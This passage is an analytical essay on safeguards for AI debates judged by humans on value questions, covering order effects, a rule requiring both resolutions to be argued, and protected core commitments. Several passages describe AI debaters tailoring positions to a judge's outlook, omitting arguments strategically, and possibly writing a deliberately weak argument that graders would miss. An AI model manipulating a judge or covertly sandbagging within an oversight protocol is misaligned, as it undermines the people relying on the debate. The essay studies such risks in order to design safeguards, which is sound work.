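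In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would eliminate the order effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, and fewer of them rated their pair of cases the same (39%, compared with 54%). But the order of the cases swayed them just as much. Among all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first.

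Being familiar with the cases, claiming expertise on them, or having held a stable opinion about them before the experiment didn't reduce the effect either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the shares were 56% and 26%, a larger gap than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. A debate organiser therefore can't rely on expert judges, or on telling judges to reflect carefully, instead of controlling the order.

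The effect of order on principles did not replicate. In the 2015 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came second and 59% when it came first, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 result. Only 66 of the philosophers were in the conditions closest to the original experiment, too few to show whether the 2012 result was a fluke. The 2012 results were already mixed, since order affected philosophers' views on two of the three principles and other people's views on only the third. So there is fairly strong evidence that order changes judgments about particular cases, but only weak evidence that it changes people's principles. Order may therefore be less useful to a debater who needs the judge to permanently abandon a general commitment than to one who only needs a verdict on a particular case.

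Order doesn't affect every kind of philosophical judgment. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* reports that its author expected considerable instability, both across situations and between groups of people, and wrongly predicted the result of every experiment in the review. Judgments about trolley cases may be unusually sensitive to order. Nobody knows whether judgments about the tensions in a debate on health spending would be similarly sensitive or more stable.

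### Could the effect be learning?

A person who changes her answer to Switch after reading Push may have learned something from Push. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call this an updating effect and argue that it is not, by itself, evidence that a judgment is unreliable. They reserve the name "genuine ordering effect" for a difference between orders that remains when people answer only after seeing everything. They see only weak evidence that intuitions about thought experiments show genuine ordering effects, and argue that if such effects did discredit these intuitions, the same effects would also discredit perception, memory and testimony, which are sensitive to order in the same way. The order itself is sometimes informative. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl learns something different from one who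 sees the scowl first.

One reply is that philosophers are unlikely to learn anything about trolley cases in a few minutes. Another is that participants answered the question about double effect after reading all the cases, so the difference between 46% and 62% counts as a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition. But that difference didn't replicate, and the results that did come from people who rated each case before reading the next.

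The evidence for real ordering effects is better for judgments about facts. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes research in which doctors' diagnoses depended on whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first, even though they always saw both. Experiments on trials also show that the order of evidence can influence a decision. Most found that later evidence counts for more, but some found that earlier evidence does, so a judge has no simple rule for correcting the effect.

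Horne and Livengood's distinction suggests a useful way to test for order effects in a debate, which is to give comparable groups of judges the same arguments in different random orders. Each judge votes only after hearing every tension, so if verdicts still depend on the order, the difference is hard to attribute to what the arguments taught the judges. The order itself can't be informative, as the mother's changing expression was, because it was drawn at random.

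The distinction also suggests adding to the rule a request that judges not settle any tension until they have heard the last one. The health-service judge got into trouble because she gave up a commitment at each step and treated the loss as final, much as participants in the trolley experiments had to commit to one rating before seeing the next case. Waiting might reduce the effect of order, but no experiment seems to have tested that with tensions, and some judges will decide early despite the instructions.

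In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the results puzzling for another reason. Moral philosophers have discussed the trolley cases for decades. Someone who has taught them for years should remember what she thinks and repeat it, and the order of the questions can't change what she remembers. If some philosophers did produce new answers on the spot, perhaps they had never settled on an opinion. Rini also points out that philosophers can build theories on what John Rawls called considered judgments, which are confident and stable, rather than on every reaction they have. And a majority of the philosophers seem to have been immune to the order effect. One comparison from the 2012 study reversed the order of two pairs of cases at once, and support for double effect fell from about two-thirds to under a third. Rini infers that 42% of philosophers were susceptible to the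 order effect.

The 2015 study was partly an answer to this objection. In it, 77% of the philosophers said they knew the trolley cases and the doctrine, and 40% said their opinions on them had been stable. Both groups were just as open to order effects as everyone else. But professionals might not like to admit that their opinions are unstable, so these reports may not identify the people Rini has in mind. Some potential debate judges may be immune to order effects, but asking them is not a reliable way to find out which ones.

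### Why one order usually does more than the other

Order effects in moral judgment tend to be asymmetric, with one case affecting judgments of another but not the reverse. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews an earlier experiment in which 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they considered it first, but only 78% did after considering the push. Between 46% and 48% accepted the push, whether they considered it first or second.

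Wiegmann and colleagues produced a stronger version of this effect with 50 participants at the University of Göttingen. They placed three intermediate cases between pushing and diverting, so each case differed only slightly from the next. In every case, an employee could save three railway workers by an action that would kill one person. Half of the participants started with pushing and ended with diverting, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. Participants rated each action from 1 (he should not do it at all) to 6 (he absolutely should).

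| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the train | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Pushing the person | 2.16 | 2.16 |

Roughly seven in ten participants supported diverting the train when that case came first, and roughly seven in ten opposed it when that case came last. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 still rejected diverting the train four cases later. The 17 people who began by accepting the diversion were much less consistent, and 11 of them had switched to disagreeing by the time they reached the push.

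Wiegmann and colleagues offer two explanations, but their data don't show which is right. People may feel that a prohibition needs a reason and a permission doesn't. If so, someone who condemns pushing a man to his death would think of a principle, such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to the cases that follow, while someone who approves of diverting a train would have no principle to apply. Alternatively, the push may provoke an emotion too strong for any earlier answer to shift, while diverting the train leaves people calmer and easier to influence.

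Similar effects turn up in law. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) ran five studies with 1,023 participants, some deciding alone and some in groups. In one study, participants acted as the court in the case of a patient who wanted to end his life in hospital so that two other people could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and depression in the other. Across the studies, one case in a pair typically drew the same response in either position, while responses to the other shifted with the order. Troop and Lagnado also found a new effect, which a desire to be consistent can't explain. People who saw the changeable case second sometimes moved away from their answer to the earlier case. The earlier case might draw attention to a consideration people would otherwise miss, but the paper's preprint reports that attempts to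 produce the effect by highlighting the relevant information failed.

This lopsidedness limits what a random order can do. In a debate about whether to divert the train, the no side wants the judge to consider the pushing case first, and a random order puts it first half of the time. In the Göttingen experiment, an even mixture of the two sequences would leave support for diverting at about 50%, compared with 85% in a separate group of 20 people who considered only the diverting case. The groups were small and the experiment had no opponent to rebut the comparison, so the exact figures mean little for a debate. But they show that a debater can gain from getting a repellent comparison onto the list even if it can't choose when the comparison comes up.

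On the other hand, a random order could disrupt an attack made in small steps, like the one Adeimantus complained of. Wiegmann and colleagues think their effect was so strong because neighbouring cases were so similar, though they say this still needs a direct test. Five cases can be ordered in 120 ways, only one of which leads step by step from the push to the diversion.

### What a random order does to the verdict

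The figures for double effect can only illustrate the arithmetic of randomizing, because they come from the finding that failed to replicate. Suppose that accepting the doctrine decides the debate. If one side controls the order, 46% of judges accept it, and if the other side does, 62% do, an agenda effect of 16 points. With a random order, the expected share is halfway between, at 54%, whichever side would otherwise have chosen, so the agenda effect from order falls to zero.

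Randomizing the order doesn't make an individual judge less sensitive to it. Out of 100 judges, at least 16 would give a different answer if the order were reversed. The number could be higher, because some judges might shift in the opposite direction and cancel others out. For all of these judges, the random draw determines the answer. This is fairer to the debaters than letting one of them choose the order, but it doesn't help these judges discover what their values imply.

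Using a panel makes the order more important if all its members hear the same sequence. If each judge accepts the doctrine with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least five out of nine accept it is

P(majority) = Σ C(9, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine.

| Order of the cases | Chance that one judge accepts | Chance that a majority of nine accepts |
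|---|---|---|
| Push first for everyone | 46% | 40% |
| Separate draw for each judge | 54% | 60% |
| Switch first for everyone | 62% | 77% |

A 16-point gap between individual judges becomes a 37-point gap between panels, because a majority vote magnifies any lean among the judges. The effect of order did replicate for the share of philosophers who rated Push and Switch the same, which was 54% or 73% depending on the order. At those rates, a majority of a nine-member panel would rate the two cases the same 60% or 93% of the time. Drawing one order at random for the whole panel would still be fair to both sides in advance, but the verdict would depend heavily on that draw. Drawing an order separately for each judge is better, because no single order can then tilt the whole panel.

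In the health-service example, a random order gives yes in three of the six sequences, no in two, and leaves the judge undecided in one. If being undecided means that the service carries on with the treatment, each side gets its way half of the time, and the agenda effect falls from 100 points to zero. But the judge's answer now depends on chance. The stronger version of the rule would reveal this, because nine judges with exactly her values, each with a separately drawn order, would probably split, and only the order could explain the split.

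Real judges have different values, so a disagreement between panels is hard to interpret. Suppose organisers form two panels of nine, give each panel one of the two orders, and call the verdict order-dependent if the panels disagree. If 46% of judges would accept under one order and 62% under the other, the panels would disagree 55% of the time. But if order made no difference and every judge had a 54% chance of accepting, they would still disagree 48% of the time. On a closely divided question, a disagreement between small panels is therefore almost no evidence that order mattered, and detecting a 16-point effect reliably would take roughly 300 judges. This makes the stronger version practical for finding very large effects, or for important questions that many debates share, but not for routine use.

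### What the debaters still control

A random draw can only reorder the tensions that the debaters submit. Suppose there is time for one tension from each side in the health-service debate. The no side submits b-c, and the yes side's best choice is a-b. If b-c comes first, the judge gives up c and then b, and her remaining commitments imply no. If a-b comes first, she gives up b, which also settles b-c. But saving the most lives (c) still conflicts with not withdrawing treatment (d), and neither side has submitted that tension. The yes side can't get a clear yes from either order.

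A debater might also improve its odds by submitting the same tension several times in different words. The yes side needs a-b to come up before b-c. If each is on the list once, the chance of this is 50%. If the organiser accepts k versions of a-b, the chance that at least one comes before b-c is k/(k + 1), so three versions raise it to 75%. Merging duplicates prevents this, but the organiser then has to judge whether two tensions are really the same. Limiting the number of tensions per side would discourage duplicates, since each would take the place of another tension, but a tight limit can favour one side, as the example with one tension each shows.

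A debater can also hide a sequence inside a single tension. If one entry on the list contains five small steps that lead the judge away from a commitment, randomizing the list leaves those steps in order. Organisers could require each entry to state only one conflict, but most conflicts need some explanation, and the debater can still choose the order of its parts.

Wording may matter more than order. The 2015 study also included versions of the disease problem that Gold and List analysed. Of the philosophers who first saw the programmes described in terms of deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who first saw them described in terms of lives saved. That 47-point gap is more than twice the effect of order on the ratings of Push and Switch, and a debater who writes its own entries can exploit it in any order. Participants then considered a similar disaster described the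 other way, and their answers moved closer to an even split. This suggests that a second description can weaken the effect of the first, but randomizing the order doesn't guarantee that the judge will get a second description.

Finally, the number of possible sequences grows quickly, from 6 for three tensions to 24 for four, 120 for five and 720 for six. A panel of nine can therefore try only a small fraction of them when the list is longer. With few judges, organisers can pair each sequence with its reverse, so that every tension comes before every other one for half of the judges. This balances out any advantage one tension gets from preceding another, but it can still miss an effect that depends on three or more tensions coming in a particular order.

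## Does it help to require that both resolutions of a dilemma be argued?

Even when the order is random, the judge still reads entries that a debater wrote to get a particular response. In the health-service debate, the no side points out that giving first claim to people in danger (b) conflicts with saving the most lives (c), and it also urges the judge to give up c. A second safeguard requires whoever raises a tension to allow equal space for an argument that resolves it the opposite way. The judge responds only after she has read both arguments.

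No experiment seems to have tested this rule in an AI debate about values. The evidence comes from research on gambles and political opinions, debates about facts, and one set of debates about moral questions with an AI judge.

### How the rule works

Suppose the yes side raises the tension between saving the most lives (c) and not withdrawing treatment (d). It gets 150 words to argue for giving up d. The judge then reads 150 words in favour of giving up c, perhaps because a hospital can't promise its patients anything if it may stop treating them whenever it finds a better use for the money. She gives her view of the conflict only after reading both arguments.

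The rule affects only the debater's choice of which resolution to offer. Debaters can still choose which tensions to raise and, unless another rule prevents it, in what order. The judge in the worked example always settled a given tension the same way, whatever anyone told her, so the rule would change none of the six verdicts and the agenda effect would stay at 100 points. The rule could help a judge who has no settled response and might otherwise accept the first resolution offered.

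Requiring both resolutions might also slow down a gradual attack on d. The remark that the service already turns some new patients away would have to appear beside a reply, such as that turning someone away breaks no promise. But a debater could claim that it was only stating a fact about the service, not raising a tension. The organisers would need to decide which remarks trigger the rule, and applying it to every remark would double the length of the debate.

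### When the opponent would have argued it anyway

Requiring debaters to argue both resolutions often changes nothing, because debate is zero-sum and they would argue both anyway. If the yes side urges the judge to give up d, the no side has a strong incentive to urge her to give up c instead.

Debaters are less likely to make an argument that helps neither side win. Suppose the yes side points out that the judge counts every life equally but also thinks it worse to die at five than at ninety, and urges her to count years of life instead of lives. If prevention saves more lives and more years of life, the no side gains little by defending the equal count and would rather use its words on d. The judge hears only the argument for counting years, and accepts it. Her verdict is the same as it would have been if she had kept counting lives, but she now holds a principle that favours the young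 over the old, and she may apply it in the next debate.

Sometimes both sides benefit from leaving out the same argument. The yes side needs the judge to keep the equality of lives (a). Two minimal repairs suit the no side, and one of them gives up (a). But few people like to hear that some lives should count for more, so the no side argues for the other repair, and nobody makes the case against (a). If someone had, the judge might have decided that a health service owes more to the patients already in its care.

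Language models seem to avoid positions that a judge is likely to reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, four models could choose which side of a moral question to defend. When told about a judge whose outlook conflicted with the opinion they had given earlier, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description of the judge. Debaters with assigned answers can't switch sides, but they can still choose which arguments to leave out.

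### Who should write the other argument

The simplest arrangement is for the opponent to write the missing argument. The opponent is rewarded for winning, so it will put effort into any argument that helps its side. But it has no incentive to do so in the cases just described, where the missing argument helps neither side.

Timing also matters if one side can read the other's argument before writing its own. The same study compared debates in which both sides wrote simultaneously with debates in which they took turns. When they took turns, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models, by more than chance would explain. The second debater gets an extra chance to attack, and nobody can answer its last argument. If human judges respond similarly, a debater who raises a tension puts itself at a disadvantage, and may keep quiet about tensions the judge would want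 to know about. Organisers can avoid this by having both sides write before either sees the other's text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters wrote their opening statements this way.

Alternatively, each debater could argue both resolutions of any tension it raises. This guarantees that both arguments appear, but a debater that wins if the judge gives up d won't make its best case for keeping d. Organisers might grade both arguments for quality, but the study of moral questions suggests that grading would miss some differences in persuasiveness. Its models argued both sides of 145 questions, in separate debates, and were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. Yet when another AI compared arguments by the same model, it rated those for the side the model had not favoured as clearer and more relevant.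 So an argument can do well on clarity and relevance but still be less likely to win. These models had instructions to win both debates, and a debater that deliberately wrote a clear, relevant but unconvincing argument would be even harder to catch.

A third system with no stake in the verdict has no reason to sabotage either argument. But it gets no reward for finding the best one, and it may have leanings of its own. The models in the study gave consistent answers when moral rules conflicted, for instance always putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If all the available models lean the same way, a third one won't add an independent view.

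Combining these approaches looks better than using any one alone. The debater that raises a tension writes an argument for each resolution, and its opponent may then replace the argument that favors the opponent's side. The judge always gets both arguments, and whenever the opponent has something to gain, the argument for its side comes from a debater that wants it to succeed. A third system could check for arguments that neither debater wanted to make.

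### More than two ways out

Requiring that both resolutions be argued suggests that there are only two, which is often false. The health-service judge can give up c or d, but she could also narrow either of them. Or she could keep both commitments, end the treatment because doing so saves more lives, and accept that the service has wronged the patients who lose it. Her commitments would then still conflict, which some philosophers think can be reasonable. A judge who reads two well-made arguments, one against each commitment, may forget that she has these other options.

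A conflict among three or more values can have more than two resolutions. Suppose a hospital manager believes that every patient should get the best treatment, that nobody should have to wait, and that the budget must not grow. She might be able to satisfy any two of these but not all three. She could resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them, so a rule that required only two arguments would leave out one resolution.

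When people can choose how to deal with an inconsistency, many do nothing. In one experiment, economists asked people which rules they wanted their choices between gambles to follow. They then showed people choices that broke a rule they had endorsed, and let them drop the rule, change their choices or leave things as they were. Of the participants, 83% endorsed one well-known rule, and 75% of those went on to break it. Among those who broke it, 34% changed their choices, 16% dropped the rule and about half did neither. Some of that half may have been unable to decide or uninterested in the problem, but a format that offers only two repairs would have misrepresented them.

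The rule could require an argument for every resolution that anyone, including the judge, proposes. But at 150 words each, arguments for five resolutions of a single tension would take up 750 words, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) limited an entire debate to 900. A shorter option is to keep the two full arguments and add a brief list of other resolutions, which the judge can ask to hear more about. Writing that list is probably the best use for a third system, because a debater could leave out whichever compromise would make it lose.

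### Hearing one argument or two

The rule about gambles in that experiment is the sure-thing principle. Suppose someone is choosing between two lotteries with 100 tickets each, and tickets 26 to 100 pay the same prize in both. According to the principle, those tickets should not affect the choice, even if their shared prize changes. In practice, changing that prize often changes what people choose. The economist Maurice Allais thought this reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage broke the principle when Allais gave him such a problem, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake.

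In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage after reading the arguments. They had 29 people make choices of this kind. Those who broke the principle read an argument for it, while those who followed it read Allais's argument against it. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money:

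| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the principle | For the principle | 32 |
| 87 people followed the principle | Against the principle | 54 |

Many people changed their minds after each argument, but in opposite directions, so the number who followed the principle hardly changed (from 87 to 86). A debater who could decide which argument everyone read would have had much more effect. If people don't change their minds after reading an argument for what they already do, 119 of the 147 (81%) would follow the principle after reading only the argument for it, and 54 (37%) after reading only the argument against it. This 44-point difference probably overstates the effect of choosing the argument, because people often choose differently the second time without reading any argument.

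Giving everyone both arguments won't necessarily reduce this effect. In a related experiment at Osnabrück, some people read only the argument against their own choice, while others read both arguments, and whether people switched didn't depend on which group they were in. Perhaps they already knew why they had chosen as they did, so they learned nothing new from the argument for their own side. A judge who has just discovered a conflict in her values might learn more from it.

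Research on political opinions is more encouraging. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) ran survey experiments on questions such as whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Presenting the rally as a matter of free speech made people more supportive, while presenting it as a threat to public safety made them less so. People who got both presentations were more likely to take the position that fitted their general political principles, which is what requiring both arguments is meant to achieve.

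In experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), two strong presentations of an issue tended to cancel each other out, but a strong one influenced people more than a weak one, even when they saw the weak one more often. This suggests that giving a poor argument equal space does little to balance a good one.

Giving both arguments equal space doesn't ensure that a judge will pay equal attention to them. In an experiment on health care policy, people who could choose what to read kept the opinion they formed from the first presentation and rejected later ones. A judge who can skim the second argument might do the same. Organisers could make her summarise both arguments before she responds, and vary which one she reads first.

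Judges can also supply the other side themselves. The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave people on both sides of the death penalty debate mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People favoured the evidence that suited them even when asked to be fair and unbiased, but less so when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had supported the other side. A debate judge could similarly ask herself whether she would still find a distinction convincing if it led to the opposite verdict. This takes no space in the debate and could apply to any resolution, including one that nobody has argued against. But a general request to reflect may not be enough. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged some participants to consider different versions of each case, the order of the cases swayed them as much as it swayed the others.

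### Debates about facts

Comparisons of debate with consultancy test something close to this rule, since a judge hears both sides in debate and only one in consultancy. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, and the debaters could show them short quotations. Khan and colleagues used similar stories with AI debaters and 21 human judges. In both experiments, human judges answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy.

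Both used reading questions on which judges had no opinion beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They rated claims true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. They then took part in a three-round debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions, and answered again.

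| Experiment | Debaters | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Humans | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% during debates and fell slightly, from 61% to 60%, during consultancies. Debate was clearly better for judges with mainstream views. Sceptics also did somewhat better with debate (69% compared with 64%), but that difference could be due to chance.

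Rahman and colleagues' results also show how much power a single advocate has. Judges gave the correct answer in 84% of consultancies where the consultant argued for it, but in only 37% of those where the consultant argued against it. This 47-point difference is comparable to an agenda effect, since only the side that speaks changes. Debate prevents this effect because both sides speak. It also made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. Those with mainstream views did so in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

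These models are now well behind the best available, and more capable debaters might give different results. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest this was because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at deceiving people or arguing. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive reduced it.

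Greater debating skill helps in factual debates because it helps the truthful side more. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with their overall persuasiveness. A choice between giving up c and giving up d may have no correct answer, so better debaters might only make both arguments harder to resist. We therefore can't infer from the 10-point gains how much the rule would improve judgments about values. The gains still show that hearing from an opponent can change what people decide, even when they have strong opinions.

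Judges in the human debates still made mistakes with an opponent present. In 46% of these mistakes, the debater defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody could answer the reasoning that had persuaded her. This suggests extending the rule so that if a judge changes her mind about a tension after reading the two arguments, the side that lost ground gets one more reply before she settles it.

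### Debates about moral questions

The only debates here about questions of value are those in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own*, which used an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge faced each question several times, with different models arguing. Its verdicts on the same question agreed 78% of the time in consultancy, where only one side speaks, and about 85% of the time in debate. When both sides spoke, the verdict therefore seems to have depended less on which models were arguing, though the study attributes much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. The study doesn't measure how a human judge would respond, or whether anyone pointed out a conflict in the judge's values.

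The debaters' skill strongly affected who won. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates against the three other models, even though each pair argued both sides of every question. If a model that strong argued for giving up d and a weaker one argued for giving up c, the judge would hear two arguments of the same length, but one would be much more persuasive. Using copies of one model for both sides removes that difference in skill, but it can't ensure that the arguments are equally good, because these models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand.

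### How small pushes add up

Even a modest imbalance matters if a verdict depends on several concessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yes verdict requires the judge to make three independent concessions, and that without any arguments she would make each one with a probability of 50%. The chance that she makes all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If one-sided arguments raise the chance of each concession to 65%, the chance of all three more than doubles, to 0.65³, or about 27%.

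| What the judge reads about each tension | Chance of each concession | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 50% | 12.5% |
| Only the argument for conceding | 65% | 27% |
| Only the argument against conceding | 35% | 4% |
| Both, equally effective | 50% | 12.5% |
| Both, with the argument against half as effective | 57.5% | 19% |
| Both, with the argument for half as effective | 42.5% | 8% |

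If each side presented only its own argument whenever it had control, the agenda effect would be about 23 points (27% minus 4%). Requiring both arguments would reduce it to zero if they were equally effective. If debaters wrote both arguments themselves and made the opposing one half as effective, the agenda effect would be about 11 points (19% minus 8%). The requirement would then remove only about half of the effect, although every transcript would look balanced.

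The calculation overstates the effect of one-sided arguments if the concessions aren't independent. A judge who makes one concession may be more likely to make the others, because all three appeal to the same part of her outlook. In the extreme case where she makes either all three or none, one-sided arguments raise the chance of a yes only from 50% to 65%.

Unequal skill can also bias the verdict without producing an agenda effect. If the yes side has the better debater, its arguments may be twice as effective whichever side raises the tensions. The chance of a yes would be 12.5% if the arguments were equally good, but it is now 19%. Because it is 19% in both conditions, the agenda effect is zero. Organisers can check for this bias by repeating the debate with the debaters' sides swapped, as Khan and colleagues did to compare their models. If the same debater wins from both sides, skill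 decided the verdict. If the judge gives up d whichever debater urges her to, she may have heard the stronger case, and the organisers have no reason to correct her.

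## Should judges be able to protect core commitments?

Hearing both arguments helps a judge who is willing to weigh the commitment they concern. But she may hold a few values she doesn't want to reconsider during a debate, especially when the debaters are AI systems rewarded for changing her mind. A third safeguard lets her name some core commitments before the arguments start. The debaters may not ask her to give these up, so if a core commitment conflicts with another commitment, the other has to give way.

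No experiment seems to have tested this rule in AI debates about values. Philosophers have argued at length about whether firm convictions deserve special treatment, and psychologists have studied values that people say they would never trade away.

### How the rule works

The judge should declare her core commitments before she knows which side they will help. If the organisers tell her that the debate is about ending a costly treatment before asking what she wants to protect, she can see that the rule against withdrawing treatment (d) decides the matter. If she already leans towards no, she can then settle the debate before it starts by protecting d. But if the organisers ask before they tell her anything, she may protect something irrelevant, or something as vague as fairness. As a compromise, they could tell her only the general subject, such as health care, and show her a list of commitments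 that often matter there, although whoever writes the list would have some influence over what she protects.

The number of core commitments matters too. In the health-service example, c conflicts with d, so a judge cannot protect both. She can protect two commitments only if one of the three minimal repairs keeps both, so choosing which two to protect determines her repair and her verdict before the debate begins.

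Protection can be absolute, or it can just make a commitment harder to give up. Under the weaker version, the judge might have to explain the argument against her commitment in her own words and still accept that argument the next day, with no debater present. The delay would remove some of a debater's influence, but probably not most of it, since much of the transplant case's effect remained six hours later in the experiments by Horne and colleagues.

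### Protection in the health-service debate

Suppose the judge protects one commitment and otherwise behaves as before. Without protection, her verdict depended on the order in which the tensions came up.

| Protected commitment | What remains | Verdict in the six orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on the order | Yes in three, no in two, open in one |
| a: every life counts equally | Depends on the order | Yes in three, no in two, open in one |
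| b: people in danger before us come first | b and d, or b alone | No in all six |
| c: public money should save the most lives | a and c | Yes in all six |
| d: treatment once begun must not be withdrawn | a and d | No in all six |

Protecting commitment a changes nothing, because the judge never gave it up. Protecting any of the others removes the effect of order, and the agenda effect falls from 100 points to zero. But the judge's choice of which commitment to protect then determines the verdict. If she would struggle to say whether c or d matters more to her, the answer she happens to write on a form decides whether the patients keep their treatment.

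Protection can also make the judge give up more commitments than necessary. When she protects b, she gives up a, c and d in three of the six orders, although every minimal repair drops only two commitments.

Judges with the same four commitments might protect different ones. Suppose that out of 100 such judges, 30 protect a, 30 protect c, and 40 protect b or d. When the yes side controls the order, the 60 judges who protect a or c say yes. When the no side controls it, only the 30 who protect c say yes. The agenda effect is 30 points, all of it from the judges who protect a, which was never in danger.

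### When a conviction should outweigh an argument

Whether a declaration should be allowed to settle the verdict depends on how much trust the judge's firmest convictions deserve. John Rawls gave such convictions an important role in reflective equilibrium. According to Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls began from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. He called the firmest of these judgments, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is wrong, "provisional fixed points".

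A judge may meet these conditions better before a debate than an hour into one, because she is calmer and doesn't yet know which answer her commitments favour. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives another reason to weigh the judge's initial commitments. A set of beliefs may be coherent merely because its owner has ignored everything that didn't fit. A debater could make a judge's values consistent in the same way, by talking her out of whichever ones hurt its case, and her initial commitments provide some check on this.

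G. E. Moore's reply to sceptics offers a different defence. Some philosophers argued that nobody can know there is an external world. Moore held up his hands, said that here were two hands, and concluded that the external world exists. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, sets out the general form, where R is the surprising claim and M is the piece of common sense:

1. If R is true, M is false.
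2. M is true.
3. So R is false.

Moore concluded that the sceptic's argument contained a mistake, even though he didn't identify it, because he was more certain of the ordinary fact than of the sceptic's assumptions. A judge facing a gradual attack on d can reason the same way. She may be right to trust d more than a series of ten small steps, even if she can't find a flaw in any of them.

The Moorean reply justifies making a commitment hard to give up, but not impossible. Suppose she is 90% sure of d and, as in the earlier example, about 60% sure that all ten steps hold. Then she notices that the steps and d can't all be right. If she had treated the two as independent, she should now be about 78% sure of d and only 13% sure of all ten steps. She should keep d, but with less confidence than before.

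McPherson doubts that the reply works as well in ethics. Confidence can be misplaced, as when someone told that a brick is mostly empty space knocks on it and concludes that physics is wrong. McPherson suggests that Moore's belief that he has hands survives the argument against it because it has other support too. Hardly anyone outside philosophy doubts that they have hands, and giving up that belief would overturn most of what we believe, including the science we use to assess evidence. Moral convictions have less of this support. There are also many credible explanations of why a person might feel sure of an unfounded one, such as strong emotion, a wish to excuse her own conduct, or pressure from people who benefit. McPherson is criticising the use of Moore's reply against the theory that nothing is right or wrong, which is far more radical than anything in the health-service debate. But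 his worry applies there too, since the judge may be sure of d only because she can picture the patients.

The reply also works only against premises that the debater supplies. When c conflicts with d, both are the judge's own convictions, so she can use Moore's argument to reject either one by treating the other as fixed.

### What protection might preserve

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium gives too much weight to whatever people happen to believe at the start. Knight reports an example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010), in which somebody sincerely and confidently judges that killing at random is morally required. On the usual definition, this counts as a considered judgment. Peter Singer makes a similar complaint about more common reactions. He argues that pushing a man off a footbridge horrifies us, while diverting a trolley doesn't, because our ancestors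 evolved emotional responses to violence at close quarters, and trolleys didn't exist then. He sees no moral importance in that difference.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person may start with a bad judgment, but she can keep it only if it survives testing against rival principles, objections and background theories, including theories like Singer's about where her reactions come from. This is a fair reply, but it isn't available to a judge with absolute protection, because the rule exempts her core commitments from that test. T. M. Scanlon, whom Knight quotes, says that the method is incompatible with singling out any class of judgments in advance as justified on some other basis. Rawls's fixed points were only provisional, and Elgin claims only a presumption in favour of initial commitments. Reflective equilibrium therefore supports at most the weaker version of the rule.

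Confidence is also a poor guide to which commitments to protect. Knight describes a person with far-right convictions who is faintly attracted to equality and liberty. Asked to name her core commitments, she would presumably choose her far-right convictions. A debater could then no longer use her sympathy for equality and liberty to challenge them, though that might be the best thing a debate could do for her. Similarly, the interview that exposed a double standard about Muslims and Christians could do little for viewers who had protected their views on Muslims.

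The organisers could refuse to protect commitments that they consider prejudiced, but they would then be influencing the verdict themselves. It seems safer to protect values but not the factual beliefs behind them. If the judge protects d because she thinks patients always die when this treatment stops, the yes side should be free to show that some survive.

### Values that people say they would never trade

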